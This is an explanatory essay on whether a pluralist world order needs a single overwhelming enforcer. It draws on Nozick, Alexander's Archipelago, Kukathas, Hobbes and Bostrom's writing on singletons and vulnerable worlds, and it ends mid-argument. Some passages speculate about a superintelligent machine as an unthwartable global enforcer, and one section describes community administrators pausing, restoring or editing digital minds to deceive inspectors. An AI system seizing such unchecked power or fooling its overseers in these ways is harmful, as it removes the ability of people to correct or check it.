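# Does enforced pluralism require a single overwhelming enforcer, and could that enforcer stay neutral?

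## What are enforced pluralism and a singleton?

Enforced pluralism is a political order in which communities with different values live side by side under a few shared rules, which somebody upholds by force if necessary. The main rules are that no community may conquer another and that members are free to leave. A community here means any group that lives by its own values and rules, from a village to a state or, more speculatively, a society of digital minds. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The first idea comes from political philosophy and the second from speculation about the far future, but the question of who enforces the rules connects them. A power that could hold back every would-be conqueror looks much like a singleton, and a singleton could presumably also end pluralism.

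### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known modern case for such an order comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. In the last chapter, Nozick sets aside his earlier arguments about rights and tries to reach the same conclusion from the utopian tradition. He lists a few dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and finds it incredible that one kind of life could be best for all of them. He concludes that utopia would have to be a framework within which many communities try out different ways of living and "no one can impose his own utopian vision upon others".

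A second argument applies even if one kind of society is best for everyone, because people would still have to find out which kind. They could try to design it, but Nozick compares them to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. The alternative is to filter, starting with many candidates and discarding the ones that fail. In his framework, the filter is people's freedom to leave. People who dislike a community can change it or go elsewhere, so a community that cannot keep its members shrinks or reforms. Besides protecting individuals, exit is necessary for this test, because the survival of a community whose members cannot leave is no evidence that it is worth living in.

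The framework places few limits on how a community runs itself. A commune may require members to share equally for as long as they stay, and another community may restrict books or sexual behaviour in ways that Nozick would condemn in a state. The framework suits people who want a particular way of life to exist for those who choose it, as well as missionaries, who hope to win everybody over by persuasion. It cannot satisfy those Nozick calls imperialistic utopians, who are willing to force everyone into one pattern. The blogger Scott Alexander later reimagined the framework as an "Archipelago" of self-governing islands.

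Nozick arrives at this picture through a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world into existence, and anyone living in that world can leave for another of their own imagining. These worlds affect one another only by attracting each other's inhabitants, so nobody needs an army. Enforcement becomes necessary in the real world, where communities share a planet. Nozick acknowledges that they get in each other's way and quarrel, that moving costs money, and that some of them will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that nobody leaves.

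Someone therefore has to stop communities from invading and seizing one another, settle disputes they cannot settle peacefully themselves, and protect each individual's right to leave. Nozick discusses these as jobs for a central authority (pp. 329–330). He asks how people would select it and how they could ensure that it does its job and nothing more, but he doesn't answer. He writes that he ignores the problem of controlling such a powerful authority because he has "nothing special to add to the standard literature" on federations, checks and balances and the like. He is honest about this gap, but it is a large one, since everything else in the chapter depends on the authority staying within its role and fulfilling it.

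The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that Nozick calls the framework equivalent to the minimal state but also allows that it might have no central authority. The entry suggests seeing the framework partly as a process in which communities that don't want to conquer others find out whether and how they can cooperate against those that do. On that reading, the communities might do the policing themselves, although Nozick's earlier argument that rival protection agencies give way to one dominant association counts against this.

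### Between open competition and lock-in

Half a century later, the scheme has a new following among people who write about how advanced AI will affect the world. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, calls it arguably the closest thing they have to a consensus on what a good society would look like after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human minds in every area. Ramsahoye also complains that hardly anyone has studied how it would work. Much of the scheme's appeal comes from fear of the alternatives.

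One alternative is to let values compete and see what survives. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes where that might end. Suppose that people can copy their minds onto computers, and that some copies save effort by outsourcing arithmetic to a module, then language, then their decisions. Over time, these copies outcompete the ones that still do these things for themselves. Consciousness is lost because it is inefficient, without anyone deciding to abolish it, and the result may be an immensely productive economy with nobody conscious left in it. Bostrom does not predict this outcome, but uses it to challenge the assumption that evolution tends towards things worth having.

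Value drift is the usual name for this sort of gradual, unchosen change in what an agent or institution pursues. It doesn't include cases where a community argues its way to a new view. In Bostrom's account, preventing drift would require the founders to live forever with their preferences intact, or to pass those preferences on undiluted to nearly all their descendants. Competition makes drift even harder to prevent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, notes that agents who don't mind whether their values drift gain an edge over agents who do, because they don't have to use resources to guard their values.

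The opposite policy is to pick the right values and protect them. This risks lock-in, where nobody can any longer displace one set of values or rulers. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill observes that every generation has been sure it knew what a perfect society looked like, and that later generations have found its mistakes obvious. He also objects to leaving the outcome to markets and geopolitics, and recommends aiming for an intermediate state that keeps many futures open. Carlsmith starts from the danger that ruthless values will win if nobody stops them. Preventing that might require somebody to forbid the creation of certain kinds of minds, or to limit growth and the settlement of space. He finds such control frightening, but concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of it.

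Enforced pluralism is supposed to avoid these dangers by fixing a few rules and leaving values alone. The ban on conquest keeps one community from taking over the rest. Free exit keeps communities from trapping their members, which would create many small lock-ins in place of one large one. Ramsahoye puts a world of closed compartments and a world with a single culture at opposite corners of a chart of possible futures. The rules themselves do get locked in. Nozick asks whether a permanently voluntary framework repeats the mistake of the utopians who wanted a static society, and decides that rigidity at such a general level is acceptable.

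It is less clear how much this protects against erosion. Bostrom separates two ways of being outcompeted. A group may lose its resources to rivals and die out, or it may live on undiminished while its share of the world's wealth and population shrinks towards nothing. A working ban on conquest and theft keeps a group from being robbed out of existence, but it doesn't stop the group's share from shrinking or its members from drifting away from its values. Bostrom also counts a shrinking share as a disaster, because more of the world's resources would otherwise have gone to better purposes. A pluralist can reasonably disagree, since a small community that nobody may invade still has the life it wanted. But the shared rules cannot keep the world as a whole humane.

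Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that both fears are overdone. They think forecasts of lock-in repeat the error of Marx, who extrapolated from falling wages and concentrated capital to a crisis that liberal institutions then averted. They expect markets and democracy to keep correcting course in the far future, and they picture a vast hierarchy of federated governments, with weaker requirements at the wider levels and basic constitutional ground rules for peaceful relations. That is close to enforced pluralism, but it relies on large regions having agreed to the ground rules. It therefore doesn't solve the problem Nozick left unaddressed, because a region might never agree, or might change its mind once it has the strongest army.

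### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom gives a singleton two main powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain has to include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies could interfere with it.

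The definition covers far more than a world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) whose plans nobody could thwart. Such a machine might be almost invisible in daily life, acting only as what Bostrom calls "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security. This version matters most to enforced pluralism because it could enforce rules without being obtrusive. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must have the vices of a large bureaucracy, such as micromanagement and a tendency to expand its powers. But he says only that some singletons might lack these vices, which is not a reason to expect that a given one would.

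A singleton can exist without a ruler. One of Bostrom's examples is a moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can see who complies, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread until everyone follows it. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is demanding enough to coordinate behaviour across society. His 2004 paper also counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every party would rather avoid. A singleton may still contain any number of independent agents pursuing their own goals.

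This breadth gives the question "does enforced pluralism require a singleton?" two readings. On the broad reading, the question is whether the world as a whole must be able to coordinate well enough to uphold the shared rules everywhere. The answer is then close to yes by definition, because a ban on conquest that always holds already settles much of who keeps which territory. An alliance that could always prevent invasion and its own collapse would very probably count as a singleton, but a loose balance of power that usually deters invasion would not.

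Read narrowly, the question is whether enforced pluralism needs a *single enforcer*, meaning one organisation or AI system that holds more force than all the communities together and polices the rules. The answer is open, because the communities might police the rules jointly with no superior (coalition enforcement). Two people could agree on every fact about a world that a stable alliance keeps in order and still disagree about whether it needed a singleton, because they had different readings in mind. This report is mostly about the narrow question, since it is the one that bears on whether anybody must be trusted with overwhelming force.

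### The paradox

Put together, the two ideas produce a paradox with three steps.

1. To make the shared rules hold for everyone, the enforcer must be stronger than any violator, including the strongest community and any group of communities acting together.
2. A power that can stop every violator can also dominate everyone, the peaceful communities included.
3. An enforcer too weak to dominate is too weak to stop the strongest violators, and so the rules go unenforced just where they matter most.

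The second step concerns only what an enforcer is able to do. An enforcer might never collect a tax or move a border and still be able to do both. The first of Bostrom's two powers makes restraint harder, even for a well-designed enforcer. If it let a rival grow strong enough to topple it, it would lose the strength that the first step requires. It therefore has a reason to suppress challengers as well as conquerors, and a community arming itself out of fear of the enforcer may look much like one arming itself to invade its neighbours.

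None of this is conclusive. If defending a territory took far fewer resources than seizing it, a modest enforcer might be enough. Dividing force among many holders might stop a conqueror without making that force available to a tyrant. Still, the difficulty recurs in recent work. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that exit rights hold against any entity only if some higher mechanism can override that entity, and nobody can exit from the mechanism itself. The essay judges this probably not fatal, because classical liberalism already accepts such a layer in the form of the state, but adds that the gaps in capability between enforcers and violators may be enormous in a world with advanced AI.

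The comparison with the state is weaker than it looks, because a bad singleton faces none of the checks that a bad state does. Bostrom notes that other states may overtake a bad state or intervene in it, some of its people may emigrate, and reformers can cite better-run societies abroad as examples. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce the hazard by deliberately maintaining a variety of different societies within itself. Enforced pluralism would supply that variety, but the communities meant to keep the singleton in check would exist only as long as it allowed them to.

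## What would an enforcer have to do?

An enforcer's tasks determine how strong it must be and how unpleasant it would be to live under. Nozick mentions only a few tasks. Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) gives a longer list. In it, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives set up communities that show only wholesome films, followers of Ayn Rand set up communities without business regulation, and some dieters set up one where nobody may leave open boxes of donuts around at work. Most communities have a charter and admit only people who agree with it.

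### UniGov's tasks

The wizard then sets up a central government, UniGov. Every community contributes to its army, whose only job at first is to defeat anyone who invades a neighbour. UniGov also curbs harms that cross borders, so it soon uses the army against any community that refuses to cut carbon emissions that endanger the others. It stops anyone from broadcasting to a community, or importing televisions into it, against that community's wishes.

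Alexander considers UniGov's most important task to be the one concerning children. His example is an atheist lesbian born in a conservative Christian community. She can go to a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket and fly out the next day. If anyone uses the slightest coercion to keep her, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Younger children may not know that they can leave, so UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities. People who use a high-tax community's schools and then move away to avoid its taxes pay a higher rate in their new home. Finally, anyone with enough supporters gets a ship to found a new community.

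These tasks differ greatly in how much the enforcer would have to intervene inside communities. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Task | What the enforcer must know | What force it needs | How far it reaches inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping new communities start | Who wants land, and which land is free | Almost none while free land lasts | Not at all |
| Stopping invasions | Who is massing troops, and who attacked | More than the strongest community or alliance | Very little, unless communities can hide weapons |
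| Curbing cross-border harms | Where a harm comes from, and how large it is | Enough to close an industry against its government's will | Into the industries concerned |
| Blocking unwanted media | What each community refuses, and what others send | Control over broadcasts, networks and trade | Into the sender's media and the receiver's connections |
| Taxing people who leave | What they received, and why they moved | Tax collection in their new home | Into personal records |
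| Guaranteeing exit | Who wants to leave, and who is threatening them | Protection for one person against a whole community | Into families |
| Informing children | What every child learns | Power to overrule parents and schools | Into every childhood |

The enforcer has so little to do in the top row only because the wizard supplies empty islands. Alexander admits that the real world has no such frontier, and Ramsahoye points out that existing states own the vast majority of the land. To help new communities start, an enforcer would have to take territory from old ones, which is about as large a power as any government has.

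Curbing harms also gives the enforcer discretion, because someone has to decide what counts as a harm. Alexander distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers little besides violence and theft, from a loose one that includes indirect damage to society, such as the effect of tobacco advertisements. He worries that the loose principle lets every faction present whatever it dislikes as a harm. But UniGov has to go beyond the strict principle to curb carbon emissions, which are an indirect harm, and a community could then complain that its neighbour's way of life is corrupting its young people.

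Some of the tasks also work against each other. Ramsahoye's article describes a "symmetry problem": the barriers that protect a culture from outside influence also trap its members and suppress dissent. When UniGov blocks broadcasts at the request of a community's leaders, it helps keep the members ignorant, and then has to send a teacher to undo the damage. The tax on leavers makes it more expensive to use the right of exit that UniGov is supposed to protect. Alexander sees that the lesbian should not have to subsidise the community that oppressed her, and suggests that she might pay UniGov instead, but then UniGov itself would be charging her to leave.

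In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, posted on the forum LessWrong, EverythingWrongWithSSC asks who controls UniGov's army, who teaches the children's class and who decides its curriculum. The critic also notes that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Alexander has no answer to these questions and simply imagines that everyone is patriotic about UniGov because it protects their differences.

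### Is exit the most intrusive task?

An enforcer would probably find it harder to detect coercion against leaving a community than to detect an invasion. An invasion is public, and its victims have every reason to report it. Coercion against leaving happens inside a community, often inside a family, and the person with most to report may be unable to reach the embassy. Migration figures don't help much, because if nobody has left a community for ten years, an outsider can't tell from the figures whether its members are contented or terrified.

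This contrast holds only if the enforcer can detect an invasion in time to stop it. UniGov's army responds once somebody tries to invade, which is enough if an attack takes weeks to prepare. But if a community could build a decisive weapon in a basement, the enforcer would have to find the weapon before anyone used it, which would require access to basements everywhere. Stopping invasions would then be as intrusive as protecting exit, perhaps more.

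Nuclear inspection is an existing, mild version of this. The blog post *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* compares UniGov with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The agency can make smaller countries accept its rules, although more powerful ones can ignore it. The post credits the agency's success to its narrow mandate and argues that the more urgently the world needs a central power, the less that power should be allowed to do. This is sensible advice, but even a narrow mandate can allow deep intrusion into private life. An agency whose only task was protecting exit might have grounds to enter any home, question any parent, or read private letters in case they contained threats.

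How much the enforcer must intrude also depends on what it promises. A purely formal right to leave is one of the easier rules to uphold, because the enforcer can keep an embassy open and refuse to send fugitives back without learning much about anyone's private life. Making sure that nobody is too frightened to go to the embassy takes far more intrusion, and making sure that everyone grows up able to consider going takes even more. If people must be able to leave in practice, protecting exit is the enforcer's most intrusive task, provided that communities cannot hide weapons capable of conquest.

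### The dispute over exit

Political philosophers disagree about how much an enforcer should promise. In *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2001) compares two imaginary societies that both forbid anyone to start using force.

In the first, the Federation of Liberty, the ban applies only between communities. Outsiders may shelter people who escape, and nobody has to send them back. A captive may also appoint someone to rescue them. But outsiders may not force their way in to look for captives, inspect a community's records on suspicion or stop it from jamming their broadcasts. People who cannot get a message out therefore get no help. Kukathas accepts that such a federation might contain slavery and could turn out to be one "of not much liberty at all".

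In the second, the Union of Liberty, the ban also applies inside every community, and outsiders may intervene to uphold it. A central court then has to rule on what liberty requires and who may intervene. Its rulings must be final, or each community would certify its own compliance. Kukathas thinks the most powerful groups would more than likely capture this court. He sees no third possibility and prefers the Federation because he objects to creating any power whose decisions can't be appealed.

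His later book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) builds a theory on this preference. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the liberal society is the sea, its associations are the islands, and people who don't want to follow an island's rules leave or face exclusion. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes Kukathas calling exit an inalienable right, and the individual's only fundamental right, whether or not the community recognises it. But in the Federation no outsider may go in uninvited to enforce it, so the right protects people who cannot summon help only once they have got out.

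Kukathas also sets a low bar for being free to leave. His example is Fatima, a village wife and mother who has accepted her role and doesn't want to live anywhere else. He considers her free even if she doesn't know she could leave, because nobody is stopping her and she has not rejected her life. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, think the example persuades only because Fatima is content. They imagine Meliha, who lives in a similar closed community and finds its treatment of women outrageous, but stays because she believes no other kind of community exists. Telling her the truth might not be enough, because she might not survive the journey, and if she did, she would lack the skills to live decently among strangers.

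Kukathas can reply that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises someone's wages makes quitting more expensive for them, but does nothing wrong. Baccarini and Perhat answer that all of Meliha's prospects outside her community are miserable, and that the community's own policies made them so. That distinction seems right, and an enforcer could use it, but only after finding out how the community had brought her up. Baccarini and Perhat also need a standard for a decent life that isn't just one culture's preference. They draw on the political theorist Brian Barry, who observes that people throughout history have punished those they hate in much the same ways, including pain, hunger and imprisonment. An enforcer could treat these as bad everywhere without endorsing any particular way of life.

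Education is a harder case. Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) discusses communities that deny their children a good education, arguing that a traditional life doesn't require one. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Those children may leave the Amish as adults, but they will be less prepared for life elsewhere.

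The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* sets out four conditions that the political theorist William Galston proposed for a meaningful right to exit. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be fit to take part in another way of life. An enforcer might be able to tell people about the alternatives in a single lesson, but teaching them to assess those alternatives and preparing them for another way of life would require years of schooling. To check that they were free from brainwashing, the enforcer would have to judge their whole upbringing.

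Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argues in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that women need a realistic right to leave their communities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she also questions the emphasis on leaving. A devout Catholic woman may want to stay in her church and have a say in it. This objection is fair, but giving members a say in every community would require rewriting how communities govern themselves, which enforced pluralism exists largely to prevent.

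An enforcer may also misread what it sees. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh responds to Okin's wider criticism of group rights by arguing that inequality between the sexes cannot be measured beyond a certain point. He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear a headscarf, partly to reassure their parents that school would not corrupt them, while many French feminists saw only subordination. A government can also use the language of children's freedom to attack a whole culture. According to the encyclopedia, China has defended barring Uighur children from mosques and their language from classrooms, partly as a way of keeping the children's futures open.

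Kukathas's critics are right that a formal right of exit does little for Meliha, but doing more for her requires, as he says, an authority that has access to communities and can make final rulings on what it finds there. Enforced pluralism is an attempt at the third option, which he rules out, where the central power enforces exit and leaves other liberties to the communities. This requires less enforcement than the Union of Liberty would, but a court must still decide what counts as being free to leave.

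### Debts, families, crimes and children

Even a well-intentioned court would struggle with the cases Nozick lists near the end of his book. He lists them to show how much work remains and doesn't try to settle them.

Suppose a community pays for someone's medical training, and she explicitly agrees to work there afterwards. If the enforcer lets her leave as soon as she is trained, communities will stop paying for long training. If it makes her stay until she has repaid them, communities can easily use debt to keep people from leaving. Kukathas describes labourers whose loans have terms so harsh that they can never repay them, and customs that pass debts on to children. To distinguish fair debts from traps, the enforcer would have to review contracts in communities with very different ideas of fairness.

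The enforcer also can't simply defer to whatever people signed. Nozick believes that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Kukathas suggests instead that people who sign such a contract can always refuse to perform it, though they may owe compensation. His rule is safer for enforced pluralism, because communities could otherwise require new members to permanently give up their right to leave.

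People who leave a community may also want a share of its property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two Hutterites, members of a Christian group that holds property in common, sued for a share of their colony's assets after it expelled them. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim. The court respected the colony's way of life, but its ruling also meant that a person could work there for decades and leave with nothing.

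Family duties can at least be converted into payments. A father who moves away may have to keep supporting his children, and the enforcer could collect the money without making him stay. Crimes are harder to handle. Communities need to be able to punish a murderer who asks to leave, but a community could also block exit by making apostasy a crime or by charging everyone who tries to leave with theft. The enforcer would therefore need to review each community's criminal law and sometimes the evidence in individual cases.

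Children are the hardest case because others decide for them. Nozick says they must somehow learn what alternatives exist, and he understands why a strict community might not want them to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away. Kukathas would leave them with their parents, and he admits this puts vulnerable children at the mercy of their groups. Intervention can also go wrong. In 2008, the Texas authorities removed 439 children and young women from a religious sect's ranch after allegations of rape, child abuse and forced underage marriage. The removal gave the most vulnerable members a chance to leave, but some of the women said they did not want to go.

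### A digital member who asks to leave

Imagine a community of ten thousand digital members whose minds run as software on computers the community owns. One member, Tamsin, wants to move elsewhere, and the administrators refuse to release her. The case is speculative, but it is a useful test because the administrators fully control things that human rulers control only partly.

Unlike a human dissident, who might slip away to an embassy, Tamsin cannot leave or contact anyone outside unless the administrators transfer her or pass on her message. They could pause her as soon as she asked, or restore her from a backup made before she had the idea. If the enforcer asked about her, they could present a copy edited to be happy there. So the enforcer would need a way to communicate with every member that the administrators could not block or imitate. In practice, it would probably have to install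 equipment in the community's computers and have more control over them than the community itself has.

The enforcer would also need a reliable record of every time the administrators paused, copied or altered a member, since an interview with her proves little if the administrators rewrote her an hour earlier. It would have to know about every computer, because the administrators might keep some members on undeclared machines. Inspectors would therefore need to track chips and electricity use and be able to search buildings.

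Suppose the inspectors find Tamsin and she still wants to leave. Moving software normally means copying it and deleting the original. If the administrators secretly keep a copy, a second Tamsin remains a prisoner. To rule this out, the enforcer would have to search every storage device that the community might use. If it found a second Tamsin already running, it could hardly justify deleting her, and would have to ask what she wanted too. The administrators might also object that Tamsin's memories contain other members' secrets, or that her mind depends on code they own. Nozick's question about what people may take when they leave a community would then apply to Tamsin's own mind. She would also need a computer to run on, so someone would have to provide a digital version of UniGov's capital, which admits everyone.

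The enforcer would have to seize the computers intact. Destroying them would kill Tamsin and everyone else on them, so threatening to burn the city would be useless. The enforcer's inspectors might be able to read every member's thoughts. An automated inspector that reported only requests to leave would be less alarming, but the community would have to trust whoever built it, and the enforcer would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with it.

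The administrators could keep their members much more easily by making minds that never want to leave. Ramsahoye mentions that a state could manufacture members who share its values from the start, and would then not need to lock them in. Such a state could give the enforcer full access and tell every member about the alternatives, and still lose nobody.

Upbringing has always shaped what people want, but unreliably. The Christian parents in Alexander's example did what they could and still had an atheist daughter, and UniGov's embassy exists for people like her. Reliable design would prevent such people from existing. By the standard Kukathas applies to Fatima, the designed members would be free, since nobody stops them from leaving and they have not rejected their lives.

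Nozick's own argument is also weaker if a ruler can design people's preferences. In his thought experiment, people can imagine new worlds and are free to leave for them. He argues that no world ruled by an exploitative absolute monarch could be stable, because the subjects would leave for the same world without the monarch. This assumes that the monarch cannot choose what the subjects prefer. If they were built to enjoy serving, they could not imagine a world they would rather live in, so the monarchy would count as stable. Nozick also proposes filtering out communities that people choose to leave, but the subjects' staying would not be evidence that this one was good for them.

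To close this loophole, the enforcer would have to regulate how communities make minds. It might require every new mind to be able to understand other ways of life and come to prefer one. This would be hard to test. If inspectors described the alternatives to a thousand members and none wanted to leave, the inspectors might not be able to tell whether the community had designed them to refuse or simply suited them. Ramsahoye would allow targeted, non-violent intervention against a regime that uses the principle of non-interference to suppress its members' rights. But these members would have no suppressed wish to leave, and an enforcer that intervened anyway would be deciding which kinds of mind a community may create.

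## Why might only an overwhelming power be able to do it?

Nearly all of an enforcer's tasks require that no community be able to refuse to cooperate with it. Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) makes the classic argument that people need such a power. Hobbes writes mainly about individuals and families, but he describes cities and kingdoms as larger families, and his argument applies to communities with little change.

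### Hobbes and the last word

Hobbes thinks people can see that peace would be good for them and agree on rules for keeping it. But the agreement alone makes nobody safe, because people who keep their word may lose out to those who don't. "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words," he writes. So everyone sensibly relies on their own strength, which can lead to conflict even if nobody is wicked. A kingdom that only wants security may still try to weaken or subdue its neighbours because it fears they will invade.

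Hobbes doesn't think people can protect themselves for long by forming alliances. A small alliance tempts enemies to attack, because a few extra recruits could be enough for them to win. If a great many people join but all follow their own judgement, they disagree about how to use their strength, and a much smaller united group can beat them. If they accept a single command for one war, they fall out once they have won and no longer share an enemy. He concludes that people must permanently hand over their strength to one man, or to one assembly that decides by vote, and give that sovereign the final say on anything that affects the peace.

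An enforcer's authority to settle disputes matters as much as its force. Hobbes holds that "where there is no common power, there is no law", and this can be a problem even among communities that sincerely accept a ban on conquest. Suppose one of them moves soldiers into a valley it has always considered its own, and a neighbour that considers the valley stolen sends soldiers to take it back. Both believe they are upholding the ban. Unless someone can decide who owns the valley and make the loser leave, the ban gives each side a reason to fight.

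Hobbes also asks why bees and ants can live together without a ruler. Two of his answers are that a bee's private good is the same as the hive's, and that no bee thinks it could run things better than the others. Enforced pluralism exists to protect communities that disagree about what is good, so it can't keep the peace the way bees do.

John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), considers absolute rule a terrible bargain. He ridicules the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe letting lions eat them. He also says that someone at the mercy of one ruler with 100,000 men is much worse off than someone at the mercy of 100,000 men acting separately, because the ruler's intentions are no more likely to be good and he has far more force to carry them out.

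Locke objects to absolute power, not to government, and he would bind the ruler by law. A follower of Hobbes can reply that someone has to decide whether the ruler has broken the law, and that a judge who can also make the ruler obey is the real sovereign. This is a fair point about who has final authority, but it doesn't make an absolute ruler any less dangerous. Communities still have to compare the danger from such a ruler with the danger from one another, and the result depends on how much harm they can do to one another.

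Hobbes's own theory leaves sovereigns with no power above them. It requires each sovereign to defend its people against foreigners, so it assumes that other sovereigns will exist. States have lived this way for centuries and fought many wars without destroying civilisation. Anyone who wants to extend his argument to the whole world needs a reason to think that this arrangement will become unbearable.

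### Races that nobody can leave

One reason Bostrom gives is that some coordination problems may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share power at the highest level. Arms races are an example. Even without leading to war, they are expensive and can be dangerous. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, describe a Soviet biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. They blame such recklessness on rivalry between great powers, which cared more about keeping up with each other than about safety.

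Nuclear weapons are the main historical example. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) notes that the American and Soviet arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads, and that decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament even though both sides accepted that the danger was real. Bostrom attributes this to the lack of a global authority that could enforce a treaty. The record is good evidence that rivals struggle to disarm, but weaker evidence that they need a more powerful enforcer to survive, since they have so far avoided a nuclear war. Bostrom does cite scholars who think this took a good deal of luck.

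Another race could break out over territory nobody owns yet, such as distant parts of space. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonists burn up the resources they are racing to claim. A ban on conquest wouldn't prevent this, because the colonists aren't taking anything from anyone. Someone would have to allocate the territory in advance.

Bostrom's most ambitious argument concerns the evolutionary scenario described earlier, in which minds that outsource their thinking outcompete conscious ones until no conscious minds are left. He doubts that banning the outsourcing minds would work, because some people would choose to outsource from the start and others would come to it through learning and growth. Only a completely static society could keep such minds out. He prefers to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds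 that keep the capacities we value.

No community can do this alone for long. If it taxes its most productive members, it grows more slowly than neighbours that don't, and selection continues between communities instead of within them. Its leaders may foresee this and abandon the policy early. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can sustain a policy that makes the world less productive.

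This reasoning works only if fast-growing agents threaten slower-growing ones, which they need not do if the ban on conquest and theft holds. Bostrom doubts that the ban would hold. Richer agents might seize a poorer community's property in a coup or a series of small assaults, or might get governments to pass laws in their favour. To that extent, the evolutionary argument is another argument for strong enforcement of the shared rules. The rest of it supports measures that enforced pluralism rules out, because a singleton that taxed some kinds of mind to preserve others would be choosing between ways of life.

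The argument also doesn't show that the enforcer must be a single power. Bostrom titles the relevant part of his paper "Only a singleton could control evolution", but he defines "singleton" broadly enough to include a stable alliance.

### Technologies that let a few destroy everyone

The case for overwhelming power is stronger if small groups can do enormous damage. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we can't un-invent a technology.

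His main example is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, governments might close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would eventually get out. Some people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity, and the threat of punishment wouldn't stop them all.

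Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's people die or global output falls by more than half for over a decade. The default condition combines limited policing within states, limited governance between them, and a large population with widely varying motives. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

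Making people's motives less varied could in theory make the world safer, but enforced pluralism aims to protect that variety. Bostrom doesn't expect changing motives to help much. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because for many possible technologies the remaining half would still be more than enough. He also thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic, which leaves policing and governance.

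Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. At about $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Every community would have to accept something equally effective. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a community that refused surveillance because it valued privacy would endanger all the others. He compares such a state, even if otherwise well run, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

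Domestic surveillance does little about danger from governments themselves. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets whoever strikes first destroy the other side and survive. Even peaceful governments might then attack for fear of being attacked first. An effective global authority could order everyone to disarm, send inspectors, and perhaps keep a nuclear arsenal in case anybody cheated. If it had the only nuclear arsenal, it would come close to being a single enforcer.

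The world would also need an enforcer ready in advance, because nations may take decades to negotiate a treaty, while the warning before a catastrophe could be as short as hours or days. Bostrom admits that a surveillance system on standby risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on. He suggests designing it to require permission from several independent parties before it operates.

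That safeguard is a reason not to put all power in one place. Bostrom says the governance he has in mind could come from one dominant power or from strong multilateral institutions. He makes a good case that some technologies would require constant, reliable enforcement everywhere, but he leaves open whether a single organisation has to provide it.

### Assadi's three ways to stop competition

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* sets out the alternatives more systematically. It concerns what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is a past example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over it. Hunter-gatherers died, moved away or became farmers.

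Assadi argues that competition will decide the future unless one of three conditions holds. The first is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that people dislike but that help them compete. The second is that, without such a government, independent actors coordinate strongly enough to restrain one another. The third is that defence has such a strong and stable advantage over attack that a group can ignore its competitors and still live as it likes.

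The flowchart gives a minimum probability for that outcome:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

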